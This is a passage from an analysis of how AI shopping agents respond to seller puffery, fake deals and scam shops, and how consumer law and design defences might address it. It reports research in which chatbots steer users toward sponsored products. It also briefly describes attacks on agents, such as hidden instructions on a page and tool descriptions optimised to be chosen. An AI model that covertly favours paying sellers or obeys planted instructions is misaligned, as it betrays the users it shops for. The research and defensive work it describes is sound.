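At the end, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. The test seems weak, since the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and most people in every group still preferred the dollar. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot.

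An agent could ignore every adjective in a seller's listing and still do this to its user, because the agent writes the praise itself. The problem extends beyond books. In a flight-booking test by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, 15 of 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026).

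### Fake deals and fake shops

Several tests in late 2026 came closer to ordinary shopping, and most concerned fraud. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. The models bought what Manic calls an obviously fake deal in 37 percent of runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If every model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42 percent of the time on average.

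A rate like that depends on the bait, the alternatives and what the agents could look up, so it is a poor estimate of how often real shoppers would lose money. Claude Opus's record is more informative because, if all nine models saw the same offer, it shows that a current model could avoid that offer every time and that the other models' failures were not inevitable.

An invented discount is a false statement about a price, so it isn't puffery. The security company F-Secure saw a sweater with sheep on it in a scam shop's advertisement and described the sweater to ChatGPT. The assistant found the shop and reported a price of $59.99, down from $199, in a "70% OFF RETIREMENT SALE" with only six left in stock.

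The old price, the retirement and the stock level are all factual claims, so an agent told to ignore puffery would not have ignored any of them. ChatGPT had also seen negative reviews of the shop. It mentioned them and suggested paying by credit card, but it gave them too little weight and still presented the sale as genuine.

Sometimes the shop itself is fake. A company called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Some answers included risky sites, which impersonated real retailers, took over the names of defunct ones or sold knockoffs. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that these sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site,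 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it.

Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports a total of 6,795 answers. If each service gave a third of them, about 9 percent of all answers contained a risky site and about 5 percent recommended one. Risk was higher for questions about regional websites and smaller brands, so someone asking where to buy Birkenstocks probably runs a lower risk.

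The case of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, suggests how such sites get into AI shopping results. After the company went into administration in January 2026 and Next took it over, shoppers kept looking for its old website. Scammers set up copies of the site, which then appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, as did clones of the homeware chain Dunelm's site, according to Android Authority. Customers lost money and exposed their card details.

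Futurism reports a suggestion that someone had "poisoned" the model by getting malicious pages into its training data. A simpler explanation is that an ordinary web search returned the clones. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers* quotes a reply on ChatGPT's behalf saying that the fraudulent sites had been removed from its search index, which fits the simpler explanation. Removal helps only until the next clone appears, and CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real stores.

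### Facts an agent could have checked

Detecting fraud is a different task for an agent from judging puffery. An agent can establish whether a web address belongs to Dunelm, but not whether headphones have "world-class sound." With GPT-4o, a vague boast was worth about a dollar on $79 headphones, whereas a cloned shop would take all $79. These reports are therefore weak evidence about how agents treat boasts, but they show how often agents skip or mishandle checks they could make.

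AI agents can skip even a simple check when it carries a cost. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models shop for the product with the lowest unit price, which requires only dividing price by quantity. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* that the models were less likely to choose that product when the instruction was vague and the researchers charged an artificial cost for inspecting product details. An agent that won't open a page to compare two pack sizes is unlikely to look for a clinical trial to check a seller's claim.

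Shopping agents also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. In a test by the payments company Visa, agents sent to buy products such as televisions and laptops failed nearly half the time, with Gemini and Muse scoring highest (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Some failures that look like gullibility may therefore be ordinary errors in reading a page or following instructions.

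Shoppers can check one assistant's answer by asking another, and a disagreement at least shows that something needs checking. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, put 220 shopping questions to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. It found a repeatable factual conflict on 86 percent of the questions, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). Product.ai has a commercial interest in that result, and a conflict on any one question is fairly likely when so many services are compared. Prices also differ between shops, so two assistants can give different prices and both be right.

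The marketing agency Fractl tested whether AI models would recommend a company that didn't exist, and in the worst case they did so in every run, ConsumerAffairs reports. About half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. A shopper who asked twice and got the invented company both times might take the agreement as confirmation, though neither answer involved checking whether the company was real.

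## Whether the law should change when an agent reads the claim

A shopper who buys headphones through an AI agent may never see the listing. If the listing says "Battery life: 30 hours" and the battery dies after 20, the seller has made a false statement of fact, but only software read it before the sale. In the US, the EU and the UK, liability for misleading advertising depends on whether the seller misled a consumer, and a program is not a consumer.

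### Where the deception would take place

For most listings, it hardly matters that an agent reads the claim. The US test is whether a claim would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. Because the test concerns what is likely, the FTC can judge a public web page by how a person would understand it, even if all its recent visitors were bots. EU and UK law allow much the same approach through their average-consumer test. Users also tend to read something before they pay. If Muse reports that the headphones run for 30 hours and the user then approves the purchase, the user has read the false claim second-hand and acted on it.

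The harder case is a claim that no person sees. A seller could put it in a catalogue field that shoppers' browsers don't display, or serve one description to people and another to agents. If the agent also pays by itself, as an OpenClaw agent with a prepaid card can, nobody reads the claim before the payment.

If an agent reads a false claim, a court would have to decide who relied on it. The court could treat the agent as the user's tool and say that the user relied on the claim through the software. Or it could look for a decision that a person made, which would be the user's decision to let the agent do the shopping. But the user normally makes that decision before the agent opens the listing, so the false claim can't have caused it.

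Treating the agent as a tool seems better, and English criminal law already does something similar. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The main consumer rules, the EU directive and the UK's 2024 Act, are less explicit. The test under both is whether a practice would change the average consumer's transactional decision. A judge could treat the agent's purchase as the consumer's own decision, since the consumer set the task and pays, but neither law specifically provides for this.

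Some rules avoid the gap because they depend on what the seller said rather than on who read it. Under warranty law, the main question is what the seller promised. In Lanham Act cases, courts presume that a literally false advertisement deceived people. The EU blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator needn't show how an average consumer would have reacted. These rules help a buyer whose battery fails early, but not one whose agent gave too much weight to "world-class sound", which is neither a promise nor a statement of fact.

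Materiality may become easier to prove. Pizza Hut lost its case because it had no good evidence that the slogan affected purchases. A competitor of the headphone seller could run an agent hundreds of times with the claim and hundreds of times without it, as Buecheler and colleagues did, and present the difference in court. That wouldn't be enough to win a case over a boast, because a boast still wouldn't be a statement of fact. But a judge would find it harder to write that nobody relies on such phrases.

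### The average consumer and the "average Custobot"

Christoph Busch, a German law professor, has asked whether the average consumer test can apply to AI agents, or whether courts need an "average Custobot" test (a blend of "customer" and "robot"). He points out that EU consumer law assumes people make the purchasing decisions. Its drafters have increasingly relied on research into human biases, and since *Compass Banca* courts may consider those biases when they apply the test.

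Agents may lack some of these weaknesses. Busch's examples include an agent that doesn't forget to cancel a trial subscription and isn't tempted by a low introductory rate. Such agents might come closer than people do to the well-informed, observant and circumspect buyer, whom behavioural researchers have long considered unrealistic.

Busch doesn't go that far, because the research he reviews is inconclusive. Some language models make reasoning errors like those of people. In one study, models showed humanlike biases in half of the experiments and seemed less biased in the other half. Researchers also haven't settled where the biases come from. Models may learn them from human-written text, or from the human feedback that developers use in later training.

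His remaining reason, probably the most serious one for a court, is that an agent has no stable character, since how much risk it takes depends heavily on instructions from its provider and user. The shopping experiments support him. In tests by Cherep and colleagues, one sentence about the user nearly eliminated the effect of sales language on some models. Models also differ widely. A modest price increase turned Claude Sonnet 4.6 away from a number one bestseller, while price seemed to have almost no effect on Amazon's Nova Micro.

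An average of those two agents wouldn't describe either of them, and it would quickly go out of date. A judge ruling in 2029 on a listing from 2026 might find that nobody runs the relevant models any more.

Busch assumed that agents would be less receptive to emotional advertising, though he called for more research. If empty praise counts as emotional advertising, his assumption looks too optimistic for small models, because superlatives strongly influenced the two that Wang tested.

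Busch is more definite about mandatory disclosures. When an agent does the buying, he would rather make sellers provide more detail in machine-readable form than require fewer disclosures. Agents can find reviews and product tests themselves, but he thinks requiring less would shift too much risk to consumers, who would depend on how capable their agent was. The extra detail would overload a person but not a program. An early example of such disclosure is the EU's digital product passport, a file about a product's materials, manufacture, repair and recycling that will become mandatory for various kinds of product between 2026 and 2030.

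Requiring sellers to publish standardized measurements might do more about puffery than a new test of deception would. If every headphone maker had to publish distortion figures measured in the same way, an agent would have little use for "world-class sound" and good reason to notice a missing figure.

### A rule against manipulating the assistant

Busch was also one of the lead drafters of the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in 2025. The institute proposes improvements to European law, so the rules are not binding unless a legislature adopts them. They cover the design and supply of assistants, the contracts that assistants make, and suppliers' liability to third parties.

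Under Article 23(a), a business must not use the "structure, design, function, or manner of operation" of its online interface in a way that is likely to "materially distort or impair" a digital assistant's ability to perform its functions.

The model rule's wording follows Article 25(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which prohibits online platforms from using manipulative design that impairs people's ability to make free and informed decisions. The model rule refers to the assistant's functions instead. Busch thinks it would have been too bold to say that software makes free decisions.

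The obvious targets are tricks that a person wouldn't notice, such as altering a few pixels in a photograph so that an agent mistakes one product for another, or hiding text on the page that instructs the agent to buy. A court could treat "world-class sound" in an ordinary description differently, as content displayed on the interface rather than part of the interface's design or operation. That reading isn't certain, because deciding what to show to whom is arguably part of how a shop operates. A shop that gave agents a special page full of superlatives would have a weaker defence.

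The boast would also have to materially distort the assistant's work. If it only settles a tie between two equally good pairs, the assistant has still done its job. Wang's file tool is a better case for liability, because praise made a small model more likely to choose the tool even though it couldn't accept the user's file, which is surely an impairment. But larger models might have ignored the same words, so whether the tool's provider broke the rule would depend on which model read the description.

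Article 23(a) therefore probably doesn't cover ordinary boasts, and it would be a worse rule if it did, because a small seller can't test its wording on every assistant. A sensible court would ask whether the seller had tailored the text to software, for instance by trying 50 descriptions on a popular model and keeping the one that made the model choose without regard to price.

The model rules also contain a "no barrier" principle, which would prohibit sellers from using contract terms or technical obstacles to keep assistants out without a legitimate reason, such as stopping software that buys up concert tickets. Amazon would then have to justify blocking other companies' agents. This matters for boasts because an agent can compare one seller's claims only with those in other sellers' listings that it can read.

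### If courts expect every buyer to have a clever agent

Courts might instead judge sellers by how a highly capable agent would react, meaning an agent that opens every data sheet, compares every review and never accepts a seller's claim without checking it. Such an agent is very hard to deceive, so sellers would be liable for much less.

Recent label cases suggest how the law would apply when an agent reads the claim. In Brita's case, the Ninth Circuit treated data sheets behind a QR code as readily accessible, and an agent can readily access nearly everything online. In Target's case, the shopper won the appeal because ordinary people can't be expected to know that 800-thread-count sheets are impossible to make. An agent could look that up in seconds, so the trial judge's reasoning would apply again.

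Judging deception by what the average agent would have done would hurt people with weaker agents. Suppose 100 shoppers send agents to the listing with the false 30-hour figure. Eighty agents find a review that measured 20 hours and go elsewhere, while 20 agents buy. Under the average-agent test, the seller deceived nobody and keeps the money from 20 sales. The FTC's 1983 policy protects a significant minority of reasonable consumers, which might help the 20 buyers, but only if the FTC accepts that an agent can reasonably skip the reviews. Those buyers would probably be people using free or outdated software. A seller who could recognise their agents might show the false figure only to them.

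The other 80 shoppers would eventually lose too. Agents can rely on factual claims partly because the law punishes false ones. In the earlier example with 200 sellers, a published battery figure became much less informative as more poor sellers invented theirs. If courts excused sellers because agents are sceptical, agents would have to become more sceptical, and honest sellers would find it harder to persuade them.

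Courts could also err in the other direction if they judged claims by their effect on the most easily misled model. A seller might then be liable for "world-class" because one cheap model treated the phrase as fact. That would revive the approach that *Gelb*, the 1944 hair-dye case, took to credulous buyers and apply it to software.

### What the provider owes the user

A legislature can expect more of agents without expecting less of sellers, because the agent's provider and the seller are different companies. Someone selling a house can call it "solid" without much legal risk, but a surveyor who repeated the word in a report without inspecting the walls would be careless. If the seller lies about the roof, the buyer's decision to hire a surveyor is a poor excuse for the lie. Similarly, a court could hold the headphone seller to what a reasonable person would understand and hold the agent's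 provider to what a competent shopping agent would check.

In practice, the seller would argue that a competent agent would have found the review, and the provider would reply that its agent was entitled to believe a factual claim. A court could divide the loss between them, but sellers would keep arguing that the higher standard should also apply to their own liability. A legislature that adopted the standard for providers should therefore state expressly that it does not apply to sellers' liability.

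Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is an obvious source for the provider's duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal, the person the agent represents. The agent must also use the care, competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally exercise.

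An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Any duties would fall on the company behind the program, and only if it had agreed to act on the user's behalf rather than just supply a tool. Providers have a strong incentive to say in their terms of service that they only supply a tool.

If the duties did apply, a provider that secretly took a commission for steering users towards $95 headphones would breach its duty of loyalty. If an agent paid $17 extra because a listing claimed a number one sales rank, the duty of care would depend on whether competent shopping agents check such claims. Many current agents apparently don't, so a standard based on normal practice might be very low. But the Restatement sets a higher standard for an agent who claims special skill. Unless a court treated the word "expert"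 as puffery, a company that advertises its assistant as an expert shopper might owe users an expert's scepticism.

Consumer law avoids some of this difficulty, because the provider is a business dealing with a consumer. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that contracts to provide a service must do so with reasonable care and skill. CMS noted that the 2024 Act may also make a provider liable if its agent misreads a retailer's information. Neither Act specifies how sceptical a shopping agent should be, so a court would have to decide that from evidence about what such agents can do.

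### When an AI company's slogan becomes a promise

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) proposed a different basis for something like a duty of loyalty. It followed an executive order that told the agency to explain how deception law applies when developers alter AI outputs in response to state laws. Most of the statement's examples concern political ideology, but its theory is broad enough to cover shopping.

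According to the FTC, AI companies have told the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore expect answers undistorted by hidden objectives. A company that deliberately steers its system towards such an objective is likely to deceive them, unless it discloses this prominently. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits, such as hallucinations, generally don't raise the same concern, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains.

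According to Reed Smith, the FTC discusses profit as one motive for steering. A shopping assistant whose provider secretly favoured paying sellers would fit the theory well. An assistant that merely gave "world-class sound" too much weight probably wouldn't, because that looks like a technical limitation. The proposal would therefore protect users much more from agents that serve someone else's interests than from agents that give puffery too much weight.

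Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that the FTC treats puffery as a promise. The agency's evidence includes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed argues that much of this language would be puffery under the FTC's own 1983 statement. If the agency believes consumers read it as a promise of objectivity, the 1983 statement requires evidence, such as surveys, for each company's claims.

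The FTC also cites a finding that, more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on AI, but not which objectives they believe companies train their systems to pursue. They may expect a balance between accuracy, safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this.

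Sayyed is right about the slogans. "An expert in your pocket" is no more measurable than "Better Pizza", and the FTC would have trouble explaining why consumers ignore "world-class" on a headphone listing but take "thinking partner" as a guarantee of neutrality. The FTC could try to show that consumers do make this distinction, using the kind of research Preston spent years asking for into what puffs convey.

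The FTC has a better argument, though, at least for shopping agents. Inside Privacy notes that the proposal also relies on the basic purpose of AI systems as tools for solving problems and providing information. Someone who asks an agent to find good headphones under $100 expects it to look for good headphones, whatever the advertising said, and secret payments from sellers would defeat that expectation. Sayyed accepts that consumers may care whether a system is answering their question or advancing an undisclosed agenda, but wants the FTC to prove materiality in individual cases.

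Sayyed would limit the theory to verifiable facts, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to. The theory would then cover an agent's false report that it had compared 40 listings, but not its opinion that one pair sounds better. Applying the law's usual distinction between fact and opinion to the agent's own recommendations seems sensible. But it would leave users with little protection if a paid preference appeared only as warmer adjectives, as it often did in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

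Other critics want the FTC to abandon the proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputes the premise that efforts to remove bias make a system less accurate. These objections have little to do with sponsored headphones, but they could still defeat the proposal. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would guide enforcement but not be a binding rule.

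### Proposals for shopping agents

The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher want legislation aimed at the agents. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, they argue that rules on false advertising, disclosure and trademarks all rest on the assumption that a person deliberates at some point in the purchase. They are less worried about sellers' boasts than about large retail platforms that control agents and favour their own products. They say a biased algorithm may be much harder to detect and challenge than a biased salesperson.

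Their first proposal is an "algorithmic nutrition label", verified by outside auditors, that would show which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weights its recommendations. The weights would be difficult to disclose for an agent built on a language model, because the provider has no list of them. It could instead publish test results, for example that a claim to be the number one bestseller is worth 8 percent of the price to its agent and vague praise almost nothing. Users would learn more about how the agent treats puffery from such figures than from a general statement that it is impartial, though the provider would have to update them for every new model.

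Bartholomew and Becher also want users to be able to move their preferences and histories to a competing agent, and to have a real "off button" for purchases with personal or political meaning, such as gifts. Easy switching would give providers some reason to fix an agent that is swayed by puffery, but only if users could detect the problem. Because the technology changes quickly, Bartholomew and Becher would make any such law expire unless legislators renewed it.

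In *Digital Market Perfection* (2019), written before language models could shop, Boston University law professor Rory Van Loo emphasised the benefits of automated assistants. He argued that they could help people search for products and switch between sellers, but that how much they achieved would depend on legal disputes over deception, data access and leaving contracts. If he is right, lawmakers should worry about sellers who obstruct or mislead assistants, as well as about the power of the companies that run the assistants.

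The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, could affect both. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal also covers AI agents acting on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect consumers well when such agents are involved.

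EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the new general ban on deceptive design. Under Article 10(1), traders may not run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. This provision protects consumers but, unlike the European Law Institute's Article 23(a), doesn't mention their assistants. It might still cover hidden instructions to an agent, because they change what the consumer buys. "World-class sound" seems as unlikely to fall under this ban as under the Institute's model rule.

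Article 10(3) may matter more in the long run. It would let the Commission add designs to a blacklist without a new law, so it could respond fairly quickly if researchers found a page layout that reliably misled agents. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU. But the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the regulation would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

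The UK already has guidance on AI agents, though it is mostly for sellers. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. A business is responsible for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the CMA can fine companies up to 10 percent of global turnover for breaking the underlying law.

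If a shop's sales agent tells a customer's agent that a battery lasts 30 hours, the shop is therefore as responsible for the figure as if an employee had given it. If the sales agent says "world-class sound", the shop presumably has the same defence as if a human salesperson had said it. The provider of the customer's agent has to decide how much the agent should believe. The guidance addresses that provider only if it also uses the agent to deal with its own customers.

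## Ways to make an agent discount puffery, and what they cost

The easiest way to make an agent more sceptical is to add a sentence to its instructions. Wang tried this on the five models in the exploratory study of sales-heavy tool descriptions. In one version, Wang used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's request) to warn that some tools were commercial partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose the sales-heavy tool 12 points less often, while the other four models' choices barely changed.

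That warning was about business relationships, so we can't infer from it whether a model would obey an instruction to ignore words like "world-class". But when Cherep and colleagues told agents that their user distrusted expert recommendations, sales sentences lost nearly all their influence on six models. Perhaps models act more readily on a user's stated preference than on a general caution. A provider would have to test its wording on its own model.

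Wang also tried adding either a "Sponsored" label or a three-star "commercial partner" rating to the sales-heavy description. The table shows how each measure changed the share of choices, in percentage points, in three consumer applications.

| Model | Chose the sales-heavy tool at first | "Sponsored" label | Three-star rating | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −3 | −13 | +1 |
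| o4-mini | 99% | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | −29 | −15 | −12 |

The label had a large effect on every model except DeepSeek-V3, but three of the four affected models still chose the sales-heavy tool more than half the time. The fourth, Claude, chose it only 34 percent of the time, so it penalized the tool for the label as well as ignoring the sales copy. The study covered few applications, and when Wang allowed for that, several of these effects became statistically uncertain, including the one on Claude.

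A "Sponsored" label also identifies payment, not puffery. It would appear on a plainly worded headphone listing if the seller paid for a better position, but not on an unpaid listing that claims "world-class sound."

### Product data in fields

Wang's format study paired a tool that could do the job with a praised tool that could not. For example, a user wanted to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in one message. The praised tool allowed 3 recipients per message, and the plain one allowed 500. Wang presented the pairs as ordinary prose, as labelled fields with the seller's praise in its own field, and as labelled fields without the praise.

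When the limit was a number, nano chose the capable tool in 49 percent of trials with prose, 75 percent with fields and praise, and 88 percent with fields alone. Wang attributes 25.6 points of the 38.1-point gain to the format and 12.5 to removing the praise. But a fourth condition shows that this split depends on which change comes first.

| Nano chose the capable tool | Praise on the weaker tool | No praise |
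|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 49% | 84% |
| Labelled fields | 75% | 88% |

Deleting the praise from ordinary prose gained Nano 35 points, and then switching to fields added only about 3. Nano compared numbers in a sentence fairly well when no praise appeared beside them, so fields help it mainly when the praise has to stay in the listing. For GPT-5.4-mini, fields alone did nothing, but removing the praise from the fields raised its correct choices from 87 to 100 percent. Wang made these comparisons after seeing the data, and took the results for prose without praise from the separate praise study, which used the same listings.

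Nano chose the tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file in 30 percent of trials, even when the tool descriptions used fields and contained no praise. Wang suggests stating limits in the units people use in their requests, which would take a registry very little work.

Structured data can also increase a sales claim's influence. When Buecheler and colleagues gave the decision model Jev its two product cards as structured data instead of text, the price-equivalent of the claim about 10,000 customers rose from 2.0 to 10.8 percent. They don't explain why. Perhaps a claim looks more like catalogue data in that form, which would be a reason to keep unverified claims out of structured fields altogether.

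Structured fields give an agent less text to read than full product descriptions do. *From Unstructured to Structured*, a 2026 paper on product search, puts a product's extracted attributes at about 300 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), compared with 700 for the raw description. That saves roughly 20,000 tokens in a search of 50 products. But the attributes have to be extracted first, usually by another language model.

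Wang would rather have registries remove the praise than leave that to each agent, partly because of the sellers' incentives. In Wang's simple model of two competing tools, a provider profits from praising its own tool as long as the praise costs less than 92 percent of the revenue from an equal share of nano's choices, or 82 percent for mini. If the registry removes sales text and shuffles the order of the tools before the agent chooses, praise earns nothing, so providers have no reason to write it for agents. People could still read the sales text afterwards. Nobody has yet tested a complete registry that works this way.

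The EU's digital product passport, introduced by the Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation, will supply some machine-readable data of this kind. A program can open it through, for example, a QR code on the product. The passport should help an agent assess claims like "eco-friendly" or "easy to repair", but it will help little with "world-class sound". Its fields are also only as reliable as the data entered in them, as Wang points out. If a manufacturer enters a false figure for recycled plastic, the passport only makes that figure easier for the agent to read.

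### Rewriting or filtering the listing

A shopping service without clean product data could have a model rewrite every description in neutral language before the agent compares them. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on groups of five tools for the same task, where an unbiased agent would choose each about 20 percent of the time. The researchers added claims to one description that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that over 100,000 users trusted it. Six models then chose that tool in 38 to 89 percent of trials. After each model rewrote the descriptions in an objective style, the range was 20 to 38 percent.

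This result is encouraging, but the passage also included an instruction to call the tool whenever possible, so the test didn't isolate the effect of puffery. Rewriting was less effective against descriptions that a program had refined over several rounds to get the tool chosen more often. With those descriptions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B still chose the promoted tool 63 percent of the time, down from 74 percent. The rewriting also didn't change tool names, so a tool called "BestWeather" would keep the claim in its name.

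Rewriting can introduce its own bias, because models react to wording even when the facts stay the same. Buecheler and colleagues made twelve truthful rewrites of one product description that contained a best-seller claim and a stock warning. GPT-4o would accept a price premium of 2.3 to 8.0 percent for the product, depending on the version. A service that rewrote two listings might accidentally make one more attractive.

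These defences can also harm honest sellers. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, tested a system in which an AI judge checks listings for persuasive techniques, such as stacked endorsements and attacks on competitors, and the platform moves flagged listings to the bottom. The system caught 90 to 96 percent of listings that an attacker had optimised and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of honest texts. Rewriting or shortening every listing stopped a similar share of attacks but pushed 4.0 to 4.5 percent of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6 percent for the judge. However, the judge missed text that only sounded assertive, as most puffery does, so it would probably miss a claim like "world-class sound".

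Customer reviews contain a lot of empty praise too. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that only about a fifth of the review text in a sample from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao concerned a particular feature. When they added generic praise to the lowest-ranked product's reviews, the product moved up, and it moved further the more reviews they altered. Their remedy extracts statements about features, merges duplicates and drops everything else.

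That filter would delete "Amazing, love it!" but might well keep "world-class sound", because sound is a product feature. It doesn't separate puffery from factual claims the way the law does, and it doesn't check whether a statement is true. Its main advantage is that it counts a point once even if forty reviewers make it, so a seller gains less from buying forty reviews.

### Sources and records

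An agent could weigh a claim by who made it rather than by how it is worded. A sales rank that the shop calculates from its own orders deserves more weight than the same rank in the seller's description. But sellers can cite sources more trustworthy than themselves. If a listing says "Wirecutter's top pick", that is still the seller's claim, and the agent should find Wirecutter's own review before giving it the weight of a Wirecutter recommendation.

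An official ranking of sources might also conflict with preferences the model already has. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) argues that language models have hidden preferences for some sources over others, and that these steer what the models produce. One of its case studies has a model choose among Amazon sellers of the same product. A provider that told its agent to prefer independent laboratories would need to check that the agent still did so when a better-known source disagreed with them.

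Checking a claim against records costs money as well as time. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes letting agents buy small pieces of evidence. For a used car, an agent might pay the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history or £1.50 for a fuller set of records, then pay an outside registry a small fee to check for theft or unpaid finance. The paper advises against buying expensive reports for a car part costing £15 to £35.

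The budget for checking headphones is even smaller. In the earlier example of 200 sellers, one in eight listings with a published battery figure came from a poor seller. If good headphones are worth $20 more to the user than poor ones, even a perfect check on such a listing is worth at most an eighth of $20, or $2.50. Searching free reviews would probably be worthwhile, but commissioning a test wouldn't.

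A marketplace can check claims once for all its customers. Chu and Hou suggest that platforms check claims of authority in product descriptions, after their invented clinical trial persuaded all three models. A platform could ask for a trial's registration number, for example, so that each agent doesn't have to look it up.

### When to ask the user

If an agent can't find evidence for a claim, it can ask the user before buying. This is inconvenient, since people delegate shopping to avoid such questions, but most don't want to delegate everything. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would hand over routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

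In their own study of when an agent should stop, they started with a purchase in which every condition was favourable, then varied the conditions, usually one at a time. The product information might not resolve the user's stated concern, the sale might be final, the price might be close to the user's limit, or stock might be running low. Fifteen people played the shopper and decided whether the agent should refuse to buy, ask first, or buy automatically.

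Even when everything was favourable, 37 of 63 answers were against buying automatically, and nearly all of those were for asking first. The sixteen models bought more readily. When instructed to just buy the best match, they went ahead in about 40 percent of cases where the information on the user's concern was missing or contradictory. In 60 percent of those purchases, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

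Teaching models to recognise puffery may not solve the problem. A model could correctly note that "world-class sound" isn't evidence of quality and still buy the headphones because of the phrase.

Shimizu and colleagues had more success with a separate, cheaper model that checked only whether the product information resolved the user's concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the user for confirmation. This prevented every purchase on weak evidence, while agents that relied on their own reading of the evidence caught only 60 percent. It required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked.

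The researchers themselves wrote the gaps in the evidence into the test cases, so real shop pages would be harder. The cases also weren't designed to test boasts. Before relying on this method, a provider should make sure the checking model doesn't treat "world-class sound" as settling a concern about sound.

People also disagreed about where to draw the line. Giving each model a short list of one person's rules, such as "confirm first when nonreturnable", reduced unauthorised purchases by 18 to 55 points. But the models also failed to make more of the purchases the person would have allowed, with the share missed rising from 15 to 36 percent.

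An agent's request for approval can mislead the buyer by describing one option more favorably. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots instructed to persuade wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, while chatbots without that goal described both kinds alike. The agent should therefore give the same kinds of facts about its choice and the runner-up, at similar length, and leave out the seller's adjectives.

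### The headphone listing under three rules

In the opening example, two pairs of headphones each cost $79 and had a 30-hour battery and 10,000 customers, but only one was advertised as having "world-class sound". Suppose that pair also has a 60-day return period, while the other has 30 days. The user wants headphones under $100 for long flights.

| Rule for the boast | What the agent chooses | What it tells the user |
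|---|---|---|
| Give it no weight | The boastful pair, because of the longer return period | "Both list 30 hours. I chose the pair you can return within 60 days. Neither listing gives sound measurements." |
| Count it against the product | The plain pair, if the penalty outweighs 30 extra days for returns | "I passed over a pair with a longer return period because its seller makes an unsupported claim about sound." |
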